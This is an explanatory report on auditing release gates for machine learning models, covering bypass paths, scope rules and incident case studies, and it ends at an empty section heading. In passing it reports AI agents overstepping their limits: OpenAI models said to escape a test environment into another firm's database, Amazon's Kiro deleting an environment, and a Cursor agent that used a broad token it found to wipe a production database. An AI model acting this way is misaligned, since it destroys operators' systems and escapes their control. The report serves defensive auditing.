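# Deployment paths that bypass automated release gates for machine learning models

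## What a release gate is and what counts as going around it

A release gate is an automated check that blocks the release of a new version of a machine learning model unless set conditions are met. Usually the model must have scored well enough on a list of evaluations, and an authorized person must have approved it. The idea comes from ordinary software delivery, where a build that fails its tests is not released.

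A release gate can only block changes that are sent through it. An engineer can copy a model file straight onto a server, edit a chatbot's instructions, or switch on a model that has sat idle in production for weeks, and a supplier can update a model without changing its name. All of these actions change what users get, and none of them has to go through the gate. Production here means the systems whose outputs reach the users the gate is meant to protect. A path is any sequence of steps by which a person, a program or a supplier can change what those users get. A bypass path is one that lets a change the gate should cover reach users without being checked by any gate.

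### From training to users

Suppose a bank trains a language model to draft replies to its customers. Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and the training program writes them to a file in storage. Somebody then enters the model in a model registry, a catalogue that records each version of each model and its approval status. An evaluation program runs the new version on test questions and stores the scores. The gate compares the scores and approvals with the bank's conditions and either lets the version continue or stops it. If it continues, a deployment service installs it on the serving system, the servers and software that load a model and use it to answer requests. The new version affects customers only after the serving system loads it.

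Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* describes a commercial pipeline with almost exactly this structure, on the company's data and machine learning platform. Registering a new version starts a job, which in its simplest form has an evaluation task, an approval task and a deployment task. The approval task checks the registry entry for a tag with the value "Approved". It always fails on the first run because nobody has set the tag yet. An approver reads the evaluation results and clicks a button, and the platform adds the tag and resumes the job. The deployment task then puts the version on a serving endpoint, the address to which applications send requests. A longer job can send the new version 1% of the traffic, then 10%, and collect measurements before going further.

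Two details of this design matter to an auditor. First, the approval is a tag that anyone with the right permissions can set by hand without opening the evaluation results, though Databricks offers a policy that limits who may set it and can exclude even the model's owner. Second, the job runs automatically only for models that someone has connected it to, and a single call in code disconnects it. A model that was never connected has an ordinary registry entry but no gate.

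A release gate can be a few lines of logic. In TFX, a toolkit for building machine learning pipelines, a component called Pusher delivers models to the serving system. According to TensorFlow's guide to Pusher, an evaluator "blesses" a new model if it is good enough for production, and a second, optional validator blesses it if it can run there. Pusher does not push a model that lacks these blessings. But TensorFlow's reference page lists both blessings as optional inputs, so a pipeline author can write a Pusher with no evaluation attached. Someone therefore has to read a team's pipeline code to know whether its Pusher checks for either blessing.

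Sometimes the last step in a release is to change an alias, a movable name that points to one version in the registry. If the serving system loads whichever version has the alias, moving the alias to another version releases that version, and this step moves no files. Microsoft's guidance on upgrading model workflows gives the example of a delivery system that waits for manual approval and then puts a version into service by setting the alias "Champion" on it.

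### The served state

The weights only partly determine what the bank's customers read. The application puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, in front of every question. The serving system may load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour. Settings limit how long an answer may be or how much the model reasons before answering, filters block some answers, and routing decides which model or server gets each request. The served state is everything that determines what users get at a given moment, so a gate that checks only weights covers just one part of it.

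*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) expresses deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around them (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools) and C is the context of use, such as who the users are and who oversees the system. Testing M alone cannot determine B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference. The paper imagines two clinical assistants with identical weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other must first ask about medical history, current medication and allergies. No test of the weights can tell them apart. In these terms, the served state is M plus the part of S that the operator controls. No release gate can check most of C, because a change in who uses a product is not a release.

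The clinical example is hypothetical, but a real one occurred in spring 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. The API, which developers use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected. All three changes were made to the product around the model, so a gate that checks new weights would not have caught them.

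Faults can also occur in the servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. In the same weeks, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that loading the same weights at a different numerical precision can change which token (the word or word fragment a model produces next) ranks first. The paper calls such effects subtle, but a precision mismatch in Anthropic's system sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration altogether.

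### Four things that people call a bypass

People tend to say that a bad release "bypassed the checks", a phrase that covers situations with different causes and fixes. The bank's model can illustrate these situations.

Suppose a bank's release gate is meant to cover prompt changes, but an engineer edits the live prompt in an administration console and customers get the new prompt without any checks. This is a bypass even if the new prompt is excellent, because the term refers only to the route the change took.

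A gate failure occurs when a change goes through the gate and the gate wrongly passes it. Anthropic's prompt line is close to a pure example. The company tested it internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. A broader set of evaluations, run during the later investigation, included one that showed a 3% drop. The caching bug also passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Closing off routes around the gate would not have stopped either change, though better tests might have. The lower effort setting is a different case because no check gave a wrong result. Anthropic's own testing had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but the company judged the gain in speed to be worth it and later regretted the decision.

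An exemption is a rule that deliberately excludes a kind of release from the gate. The bank might exempt spelling corrections in prompts, or allow an emergency fix to be released first and tested afterwards. In production, an exempt release looks the same as a bypass because neither has a gate record. The release is exempt if a written rule covering it existed before the change.

The last case is a weaker gate, where every change is checked but some kinds get fewer tests or less time under observation. The bank might give new weights a full evaluation and two days on a small share of traffic, but give a new prompt only ten minutes. Weaker gates are easy to overlook in an audit because each change is correctly recorded as "passed". People in a hurry also have a reason to make a change in whichever form gets the lighter check.

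### The Azure Front Door outages of October 2025

Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery network, suffered both a bypass and a gate failure within three weeks. It receives internet traffic for customers' websites and applications at more than 210 sites around the world and passes it on. It is not a machine learning system, and the changes that broke it were customers' configuration data. The case is still useful because Microsoft published an unusually detailed account of what its gate did with each change, and because the same logic applies whatever a gate protects.

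*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes the normal route for a configuration change. When a customer changes a setting, a central control plane translates it into metadata that the edge servers can read. A protection system called ConfigShield then releases the metadata in stages, first to a few "canary" sites and then in widening waves. The change advances only if the servers stay within strict limits on errors and delay at each stage. A completed rollout also updates the "last known good" snapshot, the configuration the system returns to if something goes wrong.

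On 7 October a defect in the control plane produced metadata that some edge servers could not process, and ConfigShield blocked it. Two days later engineers began cleaning up the stuck metadata by hand, bypassing ConfigShield. The metadata spread past the canary sites and crashed servers. Tiwari and his co-authors put the impact on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, customers were affected from 7:50 to 16:00 UTC, starting 20 minutes after the cleanup began, and the outage disrupted 26% of Front Door's traffic-handling infrastructure in the affected regions. These percentages do not conflict, because they measure different things. The cleanup was a bypass in the strict sense, and it let through metadata that ConfigShield had correctly blocked.

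On 29 October, a different sequence of configuration changes, spread over two versions of the control plane, produced another batch of incompatible metadata. This batch went through the guarded route. It passed every health check because the bug was in a background step that ran only after a server had loaded the new configuration and reported success. In that step, the server freed the memory that the old configuration had occupied. By the time servers began to crash, the rollout had finished worldwide and the bad configuration had become part of the last known good snapshot.

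The outage lasted from 15:45 UTC until 00:05 the next day and affected connections to all applications on the platform. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements by Cisco's network monitoring service, found failures scattered across the world, whereas those of 9 October had clustered in Europe and Africa. The gate failure did considerably more damage than the bypass because the bad configuration spread globally after passing the gate.

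In its initial statement, quoted by The Stack (2025) and InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*, Microsoft blamed a software defect that allowed the deployment "to bypass safety validations". Seven weeks later, Tiwari and colleagues wrote that the health checks had all passed. The later account is probably more reliable, since it identifies the exact step at which the servers crashed, and the first went out within hours of the outage. Perhaps Microsoft initially meant only that the checks had failed to catch the fault. The wording still matters, because an engineer who took the October statement literally would look for code that skips the validator, while the December account indicates that the validator ran but finished too early. The word "bypass" in an incident report is therefore weak evidence that a deployment went around a gate. An auditor needs to know whether the check ran on the change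 in question and what result it returned.

Microsoft repaired the two failures differently. After 9 October, CRN reported, it first tightened its operating procedures so that staff would not bypass the protection system for any operation. By December it had also changed the tools. The company now calls the protection "always-on", meaning that cleanup and maintenance work must go through the same stages and health checks as a customer's ordinary change. These repairs would not have helped on 29 October, because that configuration did go through the protection system. For that fault, Microsoft made configuration processing synchronous, so that a server finishes the risky work before it reports success. It also added stages and longer waits between them. Worldwide propagation then took about 45 minutes, up from 5 to 10.

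Front Door also had a weaker gate for customer configuration than for other changes. New versions of the service's own code rolled out over two to three weeks, and shared security data, such as attack signatures, went out daily with more than 12 hours of observation. Customer configuration went everywhere within minutes, because customers of such networks expect that speed, and both outages came from configuration changes. A longer wait alone might have exposed the fault of 29 October, depending on how soon the background cleanup crashed the canary servers, but the published account doesn't include that timing.

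Health signals have also come too early in systems other than Front Door. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records an update to networking gateways on 30 September 2026 in which restarted gateways counted as healthy before they had recovered their configuration and routing. The update moved on to the backup gateway before the first was ready, and some customers lost their connections. This was another gate failure, because the check ran but produced the wrong result.

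### Design and operation

An auditor can assess the design of any gate by using permissions, pipeline code and written procedures to check whether the gate, as built, covers every path by which the served state can change. Assessing its operation means checking whether every change that should have gone through the gate over a stated period did so, and the only relevant evidence is records of what happened.

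A gate's design can have a hole even if no recent change has gone through it. Front Door's protection already had one on 8 October 2025, because a manual operation could bypass ConfigShield. If nobody had used that hole in the preceding quarter, an audit of the quarter's changes would have found no bypasses. A procedure that forbids manual overrides has a different weakness, since it covers every path on paper but fails when an engineer ignores it. That is one reason to give more weight to Microsoft's later change to its tools than to the procedural fix that preceded it.

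Deliberate tests give some evidence of how a safeguard works in operation. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 drill on Food Taster, a separate process on each server that takes no customer traffic and loads every new configuration before the live processes do. When the team injected faulty configurations, Food Taster crashed as intended, and the system halted the update within about five seconds, with no harm to customer traffic. The drill is better evidence than a diagram, but it covers only one occasion and the kind of fault the team chose to inject. It also tested only changes that reach Food Taster, so a maintenance script with a private route to the live servers could have existed throughout the drill without affecting the result.

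Claiming that a gate covered every change in a quarter requires reconciliation, which means listing the changes made in production and matching each one to a record that it passed the gate. The list cannot come from the gate's own log. Databricks, for instance, keeps a history of every deployment job run, but a model version that reached an endpoint without such a job would have no run in that history.

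## Deciding which releases the gate must cover

Reconciliation works only if somebody has already decided which changes need a gate record. This means defining which changes count as a release and which audiences count as production. Until a company writes both definitions down, nobody can call a path a bypass, because the team that used it can reply that the gate never covered such changes.

Suppose the bank requires every major model release to customers to pass the gate. In May a team retrains the reply model on newer letters and numbers the result 2.1 instead of 3. In June the call centre starts a pilot in which employees paste drafts from an untested model into their replies, and the bank lists the pilot as internal. Customers read the output of both models, but the first team can argue that its release wasn't major, and the second that its release wasn't to customers. A safer rule covers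 changes an auditor can observe, such as any change to weights or adapters on a server whose output reaches customers, directly or through an employee.

### Minor updates and fine-tuned versions

If the bank had to run three days of evaluations after every small retraining, it would retrain less often and customers would keep an older model for longer. That is a fair argument for exempting minor updates, though a quicker test may solve the problem just as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, cites more frequent releases as a reason to develop automated evaluations that can keep up.

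The exemption can let a large change through as a series of small ones. Suppose the bank calls an update minor if its evaluation score is no more than one point below the previous version's. Ten updates in a row could then lower the score by ten points without a full evaluation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also deals with severe risks, uses a better baseline, comparing a new version with the last checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that went through a full assessment. If the bank did the same, the second one-point loss would trigger a full evaluation.

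For each update that skipped the full evaluation, the registry should show the last fully evaluated version, the measured difference from it and when that difference was measured. If the entry contains only the word "minor", typed by the person who wanted to release the update, there is no evidence that anyone applied the rule.

A fine-tuned version is an approved model trained further on a smaller, specialized dataset. The argument for exempting it is that most of its abilities come from a parent that has already passed the gate. OpenAI accepts a form of this argument for models it fine-tunes, distils (trains to imitate another model) or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision). If the parent fell below the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's framework, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

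That seems reasonable for the question OpenAI is asking. If the parent can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a version trained on bank letters probably can't either. But the bank also needs to know whether the model quotes the right overdraft fee, and the parent's result is poor evidence of that because the bank fine-tuned the model to change how it answers such questions. The exemption should therefore list which test results carry over from the parent and which tests the bank must run again. The lineage record should identify the exact parent version, its gate record and the data used for the further training. Naming only the model family isn't enough, since the approval covers only one version.

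### Previews, partner tests and internal use

"Preview", "partner test" and "internal use" describe who gets the model, so an auditor can check them against access records. Previews have a good justification, because some faults appear only when real users try a model, and people who volunteer for an experimental version expect a few. The justification weakens as the audience grows. A preview that any customer can open in the bank's app exposes the same people as an ordinary release. Google reserves the term "low-risk external deployment" for small, private releases to particular outside groups, and its definition does not depend on how finished the model is. The bank's serving logs would show how many accounts used the preview and for how long, which the auditor can compare with the limits in the exemption.

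A test with a partner can be safer than a preview because the bank knows who is taking part. Google may skip its capability assessment for a small group of trusted testers, but only if the responsible governance body judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. Before giving its model to 20 employees of a partner firm, the bank could likewise ask whether the trial would still be acceptable if the model revealed account details. If not, the bank should use invented accounts or send the model through the gate first.

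A limited test can also reach the general public. Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that they had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

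Earlier reporting supports the claim that a test took place. Semafor wrote that Microsoft did not initially reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India, and Futurism wrote that a company spokesperson seemed to confirm earlier testing. The claim that the test lacked clearance rests on The New Yorker's investigation. Microsoft said that GPT-4 went through the board's review process, which is compatible with that claim if the review came after the test. The people who ran the test may have seen it as a trial and not a release. But the users in India were members of the public, so a scope defined by audience would have counted the test as a production release.

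Internal use has the strongest case for an exemption, since employees are easy to reach, can report faults and have to try a model before customers do. The exemption is often stretched to cover models whose output employees pass on, as in the bank's call centre, or models with permission to act on systems outside the team. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described how OpenAI models that the public had never used broke out of an isolated test environment and into another company's database. Restricting access to those models did not confine the risk to their users. The auditor therefore needs a list of each internal model's permissions and the places its output goes. A model that can send email to customers or edit their records is in production, even if the bank classes it as internal.

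### Research publication and WizardLM-2

Researchers publish models so that others can verify and build on their results, and many of these models never serve a customer. If a paper describes a model but the weights are not released, a release gate has little to check. But once the weights are public, anyone can run the model, and the publisher cannot recall the copies.

In April 2024, WizardLM, a team at Microsoft Research Asia, released the WizardLM-2 family of three language models and published the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The team's announcement included results from a chat benchmark and a study of human preferences. The team also reported that the most advanced of the three was the best open-source model in its internal evaluation of highly complex tasks.

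Microsoft deleted the models within hours. In an apology dated 16 April, reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), the team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process and had accidentally missed a required item, toxicity testing. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face.

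This was a bypass, because Microsoft required the test and the team did not claim an exemption. The team's explanation suggests that the process relied on people remembering each item on a list, and that the upload step did not check for a toxicity result. The team had run other evaluations, so a reviewer who asked only whether the model had been evaluated would not have discovered the missing test.

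It makes no sense to test published weights only after release, because the publisher cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Microsoft could delete only its own copy, whereas the bank can replace a bad version on its own servers. An auditor can find weights published without going through the gate by listing everything the organization's accounts have uploaded to public repositories, including deleted items, and checking whether each upload has an earlier gate record.

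### Triggers in company frameworks and laws

Large AI developers face the same questions of scope, and several publish their answers in frameworks. These frameworks concern severe harms, so a wrong overdraft fee would not trigger any of them, but the bank can still borrow from their definitions of an update and of internal use.

| Framework | Updated model | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | Short capability checks on various checkpoints; a full assessment if a material increase could undermine the earlier risk judgement | Approval before high-risk internal use, once a model reaches a threshold for AI research ability or misalignment |
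| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly, or if new conditions of use make earlier reports inapplicable | Covered for agents that substantially extend the capability frontier |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 | Separate analysis if a public model is significantly more capable than all those already analysed | Separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |

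OpenAI's framework can apply to a model whose weights have not changed if OpenAI allows customers to fine-tune the model, publishes its weights or adds significant new features. The framework's trigger for incremental updates is harder to apply, because nobody can tell whether an increase in capability is "unexpectedly significant" without measuring it.

Google deals with this problem in two stages. After post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds, it runs a short check using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size to decide whether a full assessment is needed. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly starts with leading indicators of high-risk capabilities and moves to a deeper assessment if they appear. This design works only if the first stage covers every version, but Google commits to checking "various checkpoints", which could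 leave some out. Google (2026) also describes separate launch reviews for frontier models and for the applications built on them. A similar division would help the bank with changes to prompts and settings, which do not change the model itself.

Anthropic's policy is the furthest from requiring a test for each release. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It states that these reports will not accompany each new model, so an auditor could not expect to find one for every version. A designated officer still approves relevant deployment decisions.

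The difference between a gate and a reporting duty is clearest for internal use. Google requires approval before a high-risk internal deployment, such as using a model to automate AI research, once the model has reached a relevant threshold. Anthropic's 30-day reporting period starts when the company determines that a model already deployed internally poses significantly greater risks. Its analysis may give the public important information, but it comes too late to block the deployment.

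The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) add further triggers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company applies these rules. It covers externally deployed models and, "in some cases", internal models, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Under its reading of the European rules, OpenAI updates a model's safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further post-training could cause this, as could a new integration that materially raises risk.

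OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Planned releases slip, so when OpenAI relies on the last exception, an auditor should compare the planned release date with the actual one. The auditor should take the legal duties from the code and the statute, since OpenAI's document is one company's interpretation of them.

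All these triggers depend on words such as "significant" and "material", so it matters who interprets them. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update's new governance section thin and notes a continued reliance on internal judgement. An auditor should ask for the written decisions in unclear cases, particularly those that found a framework did not apply. A release judged to fall outside a framework may have no test results, so the decision may be the only record.

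The texts also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in August OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An auditor should judge each release by the version in force on its date, which means keeping old versions. Some existing or proposed conditions apply during development, too early for a release gate to enforce. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the existing framework's "Critical" level for the first time, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* then argued for requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

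### A scope table

The bank can record its decisions in a table with one row for each combination of change and audience. The entries below are examples, and an auditor would replace the limits, roles and periods with the organization's own.

| Kind of change | Audience | Gate required | Who may exempt | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Customers | Full | Nobody | None |
| Retrained version | Customers | Short evaluation; full if the score is more than 1 point below the last fully tested version | Nobody | None |
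| Fine-tuned or quantized version of an approved model | Customers | Full, but listed results may carry over from the parent | Head of model risk, for the listed tests | Date of the parent's next full evaluation |
| Prompt, filter or setting | Customers | Short evaluation | Head of model risk, for spelling corrections | 6 months after approval of the exemption |
| Preview | Up to 200 invited customers | Short evaluation | Head of model risk | 30 days after the first request |
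| Partner test | 20 named people, invented accounts | Full | Head of model risk | 14 days after the first request |
| Internal use, no outside effects | Named employees | Short evaluation | Head of department | 90 days after the first request |
| Internal use, output reaches customers | Customers | Same as a customer release | Nobody | None |
| Published weights | Anyone | Full, before upload | Nobody | None |
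| Anything not listed | Any | Full | Nobody | None |

The last row is the most important, because without it every new kind of change would start outside the gate. The person who may grant an exemption should not be the person whose deadline depends on it. Once an exemption begins, its expiry entry in the completed table should become a calendar date, and on that date the bank should either shut the model off or send it through the gate. If the serving logs show requests after that date, the exemption has lapsed and the release has become a bypass.

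Before relying on the table, the auditor can have two people independently assign the same 20 recent production changes to its rows. Where they disagree, the row definitions are too loose.

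## Mapping every path to production

The scope table lists the changes the gate must check, but not how those changes could reach customers. To find those routes, it is better to start at the serving system and work backwards, because every change has to arrive there before customers can notice it. Following the release pipeline forwards from training finds only the routes somebody built on purpose.

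The auditor lists what the serving system reads, finds where the bank stores each input, and identifies who or what can write there. The auditor then traces control of each writer back to a person, a scheduled program or an outside company. This produces a draft map, which the auditor checks against logs, documents and interviews.

### What the serving system reads

A model server reads some inputs only at start-up and may reread others at any time. NVIDIA's *Model Management* describes three modes for Triton, the company's model server. In the default mode, NONE, Triton loads every model in its storage folder at start-up and ignores later changes to the folder. In POLL mode, it checks the folder at intervals and loads whatever has changed. In EXPLICIT mode, it loads the models named in its start-up command, then loads or unloads models only in response to requests to its management interface.

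In Triton's POLL mode, an engineer who can write to the model folder can change the live model without touching the server. NVIDIA advises against this mode in production for a different reason, which is that Triton may read the folder while somebody is halfway through changing it. In the default mode, a swapped model file takes effect only when a server next starts, which might be days later, after a crash or when extra traffic requires another copy. The map should show the link from storage to serving in every mode and note what triggers the load.

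Triton also reads label files, which name a classifier's outputs. Someone who swapped the labels "fraud" and "not fraud" would reverse the results reported by the bank's fraud model without changing its weights.

vLLM, a server for language models, can load adapters from outside the company. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, an operator can name adapters in the start-up command or, after switching on a setting, load them while the server runs. With an additional plugin, a request that names an unfamiliar adapter makes the server fetch it from a local folder or from listed repositories on Hugging Face. Anyone who can write to a listed repository could then supply weights to the bank's server. An operator can also replace an adapter with new weights under the same name, so a list of names taken before and after the change would look identical. The documentation warns against loading adapters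 at runtime in production, except in an isolated and fully trusted environment, but the auditor still has to check the setting on each live server.

Other products have similar settings. OpenVINO's *Online Configuration Updates*, for example, describes a model server that re-reads its configuration file and model storage at a set interval or on request. The running server's command, environment variables and attached storage are the best evidence of its actual settings, because the template in the code repository may be out of date. If a separate application adds the prompt or filters the answers, its inputs belong on the list too.

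### Who can write to each input

The auditor records exactly where the bank stores each input, such as in a storage bucket, in a configuration store or on a server's disk. Cloud providers offer tools that use the live permissions to list the people and programs with access to such a location.

Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer can list who has access to a storage bucket, but it reads only one type of rule, the allow policy. It ignores access lists set on the storage itself and the separate permissions of Google's Kubernetes service, which runs containerized software, so it can miss people who have access. It also ignores deny rules, so it can list people whom those rules block. Missing someone is the worse error in an audit, since the auditor can rule out a wrongly listed person with one more check. Each query covers only the part of the organization chosen as its scope, and queries run in the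 web console leave out impersonation, where one account acts as another.

AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes a similar tool for Amazon's cloud platform. The tool combines several types of rule, including organization-wide limits, and reports each user or role inside the organization that can reach a chosen resource. But it analyses only resources that somebody has selected, and it cannot produce these findings for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. If nobody selected the bank's model bucket, some users or roles may be able to write to it without appearing in the findings.

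A person may be able to change a file indirectly, through several intermediate steps. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives an example with 250 users and 45 roles, in which a developer who should reach only development storage can reach production resources through an unintended chain of roles. The paper also notes that a user who may start new machines and assign roles to them might be able to launch one with more access than the user has. The auditor therefore has to ask who can act as each role and service account on the list, and who can edit the programs that use it.

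Administrator roles in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's tool for building and deploying software, may let people bypass the approval workflow. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, therefore recommends pulling the list of users in each of these roles. It warns in particular against giving ordinary developers administrator rights over agent pools, which the tool uses to carry out deployments.

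### People, programs and coding agents

Tracing the writers backwards usually leads to one of six kinds of actor.

| Actor | Example at the bank | Why a draft map may omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Copies a model file into storage | The access dates from an early launch, before the pipeline existed |
| On-call staff | Replace a failing model at night | They hold the permission only during a shift |
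| Service account | Lets the deployment program write to the server | The list names the account but not the people who can edit the program |
| Scheduled job | Retrains a model every Sunday and saves it to the live folder | Nobody is present when it runs |
| Supplier | Updates a hosted model behind an unchanged name | The supplier has no account in the bank's systems |
| AI coding agent | Edits a configuration file while fixing a fault | It uses an engineer's credentials |

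Coding agents need separate attention because they can take steps their users did not plan. One was involved in an AWS outage in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption.

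Amazon denied that AI caused the outage. In a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026, it blamed a misconfigured role and said the outage had affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions.

The two sides disagree about blame, but both accounts involve permissions that were too broad. Amazon said in a response quoted by The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited employees who said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. It also reported that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A map of paths to production based on the permissions the engineer was supposed to have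 would have left out the extra access involved in this incident.

Four months later, an agent reached production from a task that was supposed to stay in a test environment. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. According to the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it with an access token intended for a limited function. The token actually gave broad permissions at the company's cloud provider, and a single call deleted the storage volume without any confirmation step.

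Neither incident involved the release of a model, but an agent that can delete a production environment may well be able to replace a model file in it. The auditor should draw a link from each agent to everything it can change with its own credentials or with any tokens it can find on the machine where it runs. These links should be included even if the agent has been told to stay away from production, because it may not follow that instruction.

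### Checking the draft against other evidence

The draft map shows what the permissions allow. Logs, incident reports, on-call instructions and interviews help show what people and programs actually do, though each source has gaps.

Cloud audit logs may reveal writers that the draft missed, but the default settings can omit the events the auditor needs. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* classes file creation as a data-access event, which is recorded only if the bank has switched on logging for such events. AWS's *Logging data events* describes the same default for files written to Amazon's S3 storage. Even with this logging on, Google's logs leave out changes made by the storage system's own lifecycle rules.

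An auditor with Google's ordinary log-viewing role cannot see data-access logs in their default location. An empty search result could therefore mean that nobody wrote to the bucket, that the bank did not log the writes, or that the auditor lacks permission to see them. The auditor can quickly test the search by having an engineer write a harmless file to a test folder in the bucket and then looking for that event. Even if the search works, it shows only the paths that somebody has used.

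Incident reports are good for finding routes that nobody thought to map, such as the manual cleanup that bypassed ConfigShield at Microsoft. But a bypass that did no harm usually has no incident report. If engineers have edited the live prompt 50 times without trouble, those edits may not appear in any incident report.

On-call instructions often contain the commands people actually use under pressure, but they can be out of date. Amazon said that in one incident affecting its retail website, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An auditor who relies on outdated instructions might record a route that no longer exists and miss the one that replaced it, so each command needs checking against current permissions.

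Interviews can fill some of these gaps if the questions are specific. "What would you do if the prompt were wrong at 3 a.m. and the pipeline were down?" will probably get a more useful answer than "Do you follow the release process?" Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes several weaknesses worth asking about. Someone may be able to upload a file that passes for the build system's own output, change production directly, or use an exception in the rules that protect the main code. Interviews may still miss paths that people prefer not to admit to or have forgotten, such as a scheduled job whose author has left.

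When the sources conflict, the auditor should need less evidence to add a link than to remove one. A single log entry showing that an engineer wrote to the live folder is enough to add a link. The auditor shouldn't then remove it just because a policy forbids such writes, since engineers may still have write access.

### Deleting the gate from the map

The finished map is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each actor, store and program is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if a change can pass that way. To test the gate, the auditor deletes it and its arrows from the graph, then follows the remaining arrows from each actor. If any actor can still reach the serving system, a bypass path exists.

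Suppose the bank's map has ten links.

| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training job | Model registry |
| 2 | Model registry | Release gate |
| 3 | Release gate | Deployment service |
| 4 | Deployment service | Serving system |
| 5 | Engineer | Model storage |
| 6 | Model storage | Serving system |
| 7 | Prompt editor | Configuration store |
| 8 | Configuration store | Serving system |
| 9 | On-call engineer | Deployment service, by emergency override |
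| 10 | On-call engineer | Serving system, by its management interface |

Deleting the gate removes links 2 and 3. The training job can now get no further than the registry, as the bank intended. The engineer, the prompt editor (the employee who writes the prompts) and the on-call engineer can still reach the serving system by four paths:

- engineer → model storage → serving system
- prompt editor → configuration store → serving system
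- on-call engineer → deployment service → serving system
- on-call engineer → serving system

The emergency override uses the same deployment service as the approved route, so a model released through the override may look like any other deployment in the service's log. The override belongs on the map even if the bank has exempted emergency releases, because someone could use it when there is no emergency.

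The auditor should repeat the test for each kind of change in the scope table. If a gate checks only weights, the auditor should keep it in the graph as an ordinary node when testing prompt changes, so that the path through it shows up as uncovered.

The test can also miss people who control the gate. If an administrator can switch the gate off, deleting the gate from the graph also deletes the administrator's route through it. The auditor can fix this by drawing an arrow from the administrator directly to the deployment service, so that the test finds the path.

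### Covering the paths with several gates

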